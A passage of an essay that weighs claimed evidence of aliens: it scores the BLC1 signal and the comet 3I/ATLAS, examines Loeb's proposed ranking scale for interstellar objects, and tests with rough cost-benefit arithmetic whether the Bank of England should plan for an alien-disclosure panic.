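Q is how important the signal would be if it came from aliens, from 0 to 10. It is higher if the source is close, if we could communicate with the senders, and if they know about us. δ is the probability that the signal really is from aliens. It comes from three marks out of 10: A for whether the event was real and can be studied again, B for whether it was more than an instrument fault, and C for whether it was neither natural nor human. The formula is:

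2 log₁₀(δ) + 10 = A + B + C − 20

Full marks give a δ of 1, and every two marks lost divide it by ten.

After their investigation, Sheikh and colleagues gave BLC1 a Q of 7. That fits 3 points because the source could be as near as the closest star, 3 because an exchange of messages would take less than 20 years, and 1 because the senders might know about us. The marks for A, B and C were 6, 8 and 1, so the right-hand side is −5 and δ is about 1 in 32 million. They report 0 instead of −5, perhaps because the online calculator goes no lower, which makes δ 1 in 100,000. The final score is at most 0.00007, which they round to zero.

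The scale is very strict with UFOs. Forgan and colleagues list UFO sightings as an example of reports with more than a 10 percent chance that nothing happened, and such reports get 6 for A. Even with full marks for B and C, δ can't exceed 1 percent and R can't exceed 0.1. This cap is partly a product of the questionnaire, because a sighting that is 85 percent likely to have been a real event gets the same 6 as one that is 15 percent likely. δ is therefore only a rough guide to the probability.

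The scale isn't designed for choosing a response, even though multiplying importance by probability looks like an expected-utility calculation. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a voice on the radio belongs to aliens in orbit who are talking to us. With an importance (Q) of 10, it scores 2. A signal that certainly comes from aliens 30 light years away, who don't know we exist and whom we can't contact, also scores 2, but only the first case calls for urgent decisions.

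The scale also leaves out whether the aliens are friendly, what we could do about them, and what we would lose by acting if they weren't there. A cheap check can still be worthwhile when the score is near zero. If an hour on the telescope is worth $1,000, the repeat observations of BLC1 cost about $70,000. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, they would break even if confirming a real signal were worth $7 billion, which is plausible. The data are also useful for other research.

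One advantage of leaving things out is that Q stops at 10, so nobody can get a high score for an implausible claim by raising the stakes, as Pascal's mugger does.

### The comet that might have been a spacecraft

On 1 July 2025, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third interstellar object seen passing through the Solar System. That month, Adam Hibberd, Adam Crowl and Avi Loeb considered whether it could be alien technology, and possibly hostile, in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?* (2025).

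They listed several oddities. The object's path lay within 5 degrees of the plane in which the planets orbit, though it was travelling the opposite way round the Sun, and they put the chance of this at 0.2 percent. It would pass unusually close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter (0.005 percent) and would be on the far side of the Sun from Earth when it was closest to the Sun (7 percent). It also showed no sign of the gas that a comet would release.

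The small percentages make the path seem more surprising than it is, because people picked out its oddities after seeing the object. A path in the same plane but in the planets' direction would have seemed just as strange, which doubles the first figure. Close passes by a different set of three planets would also have attracted attention. Eight planets make 56 possible sets of three, so if each were equally unlikely, the chance of passing close to any set would be up to 0.3 percent. That is still small, but it supports a spacecraft only to the extent that a spacecraft would be more likely than a natural object to take this route.

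The missing gas was a better test because more observations could settle it. By August, astronomers had seen a cloud of gas and dust around the object, a faint tail and signs of water. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) concludes that the evidence strongly supports the object being a comet, and NASA classifies it as one. IBTimes UK's *3I/ATLAS Update* reports that in early November, after the object had passed the Sun, a spacecraft measured it losing 3.17 × 10^29 molecules of water a second. That is about 9.5 tonnes a second.

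Astronomers listened for radio signals from the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS even though there was no evidence that any interstellar object was artificial. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (2025) gives two reasons: astronomers had seen only three interstellar objects, and a civilisation might plausibly send a probe. The team listened the day before the comet's closest approach to Earth in December and found nothing, though it could have detected a transmitter about as powerful as a mobile phone.

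The SETI Institute had searched comet 3I/ATLAS earlier, with the Allen Telescope Array in California. Universe Today's *The SETI Institute Releases Technosignature Report on 3I/ATLAS* reports that just over seven hours of listening produced 74 million narrowband signals. Software cut these to 211, and none came from the comet. *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that astronomers still thought the search worthwhile. The search set limits of about 10 to 110 watts on the power of any transmitter there.

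The water was much stronger evidence against a spacecraft than the silence was. Suppose, with invented figures, that the oddities had raised the probability that the object was a spacecraft to 1 in 500. If half of all alien craft would transmit loudly enough to be detected, the silence alone lowers that probability to about 1 in 1,000. If a spacecraft had a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing water like a comet, the water alone lowers it to about 1 in 500,000. Someone could suggest that the aliens had disguised their craft as a comet, but that is an extra claim, as perfect concealment is.

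The comet never came closer to Earth than about 167 million miles, according to IBTimes UK's *Alien Hope Dented*, and there was no obvious defence to prepare, so fear would have achieved nothing. Observing the comet was the right response to either hypothesis, and astronomers wanted the data anyway.

### Loeb's case for preparing

The new Rubin Observatory in Chile may find an interstellar object every few months, according to *The Loeb Scale* (2025), so Loeb's case for preparation doesn't depend on 3I/ATLAS. The paper proposes ranking each object from 0 to 10, much as astronomers already rank asteroids that might hit Earth. A 0 is an ordinary natural object. *Quantitative Mapping of the Loeb Scale* (2025), which turns an object's oddities into a numerical score, reserves levels 8 to 10 for confirmed technology that may be dangerous.

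The most useful level is 4, where astronomers start to take technology seriously as an explanation but haven't confirmed it. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) argues that without such a level, people either treat an odd object as natural until someone proves otherwise or jump to dramatic conclusions. It also warns that the scores don't measure the probability that an object is artificial.

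That warning matters more as discoveries become more common. If astronomers find four interstellar objects a year and 5 percent of natural ones are odd enough to reach level 4, they will get a false alarm about every five years. That rate is acceptable if level 4 leads to a few hours of telescope time, but not if it puts armies on alert.

In Scientific American's *How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe*, Loeb had already advised studying what an alien probe is looking for, then testing how it responds to us. He wants the United Nations to coordinate this, with advice from experts in computing, physics and strategy, so that we don't send mixed messages. This largely agrees with the Academy's caution about replying, although testing a probe's responses could amount to sending a message. He ends by comparing the encounter to a gunfight that the first to draw may survive,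 which is hard to reconcile with his advice to watch first.

*What Should We Do if Extraterrestrials Show Up?*, published in Scientific American, calls it "premature to contemplate a global policy" and favors funding the search instead. It compares this search to the hunt for gravitational waves, which succeeded after the American government invested $1.1 billion. But a well-tested theory predicted gravitational waves, and no such theory predicts alien probes. The argument is stronger for adding searches to telescopes that are already observing, as astronomers did with Proxima Centauri, than for spending a billion dollars on new telescopes.

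### A plan for the Bank of England

Helen McCaw also called for early preparation in January 2026, when she urged the Bank of England to plan for an announcement that aliens exist. The Independent reports her warning that such an announcement could make banks collapse. According to VCPost's *Alien Disclosure Could Trigger Total Financial Instability, Former BoE Analyst Warns* (2026), she argues that confidence could fail if investors could no longer price anything by their usual methods.

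A plan would be cheap to write. Suppose it cost £20,000 in staff time, and a crisis of this kind would cost the country £100 billion. If the plan reduced the damage by 0.1%, it would save £100 million, so it would be worth writing if the chance of such a crisis were above 1 in 5,000.

The Bank of England already plans for bank failures. King's College London's *Bank of England Deputy Governor outlines approach to managing bank failures* (2026) describes a framework that lets a bank fail in an orderly way while protecting depositors. The Bank is reviewing this framework as finance changes. Much of it should work whatever starts the panic, so a separate plan for a panic about aliens might save only £1 million. In that case, the chance of a crisis would have to be above 1 in 50 to justify the plan.

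Publishing the plan could also do harm. People might reasonably wonder what the Bank knew, just as the Uruguayan firms might have wondered why the tax office was writing to them. The Bank could get most of the benefit, with less risk of a scare, by adding a sudden, unexplained loss of confidence to the crises it already rehearses, without having to mention aliens.
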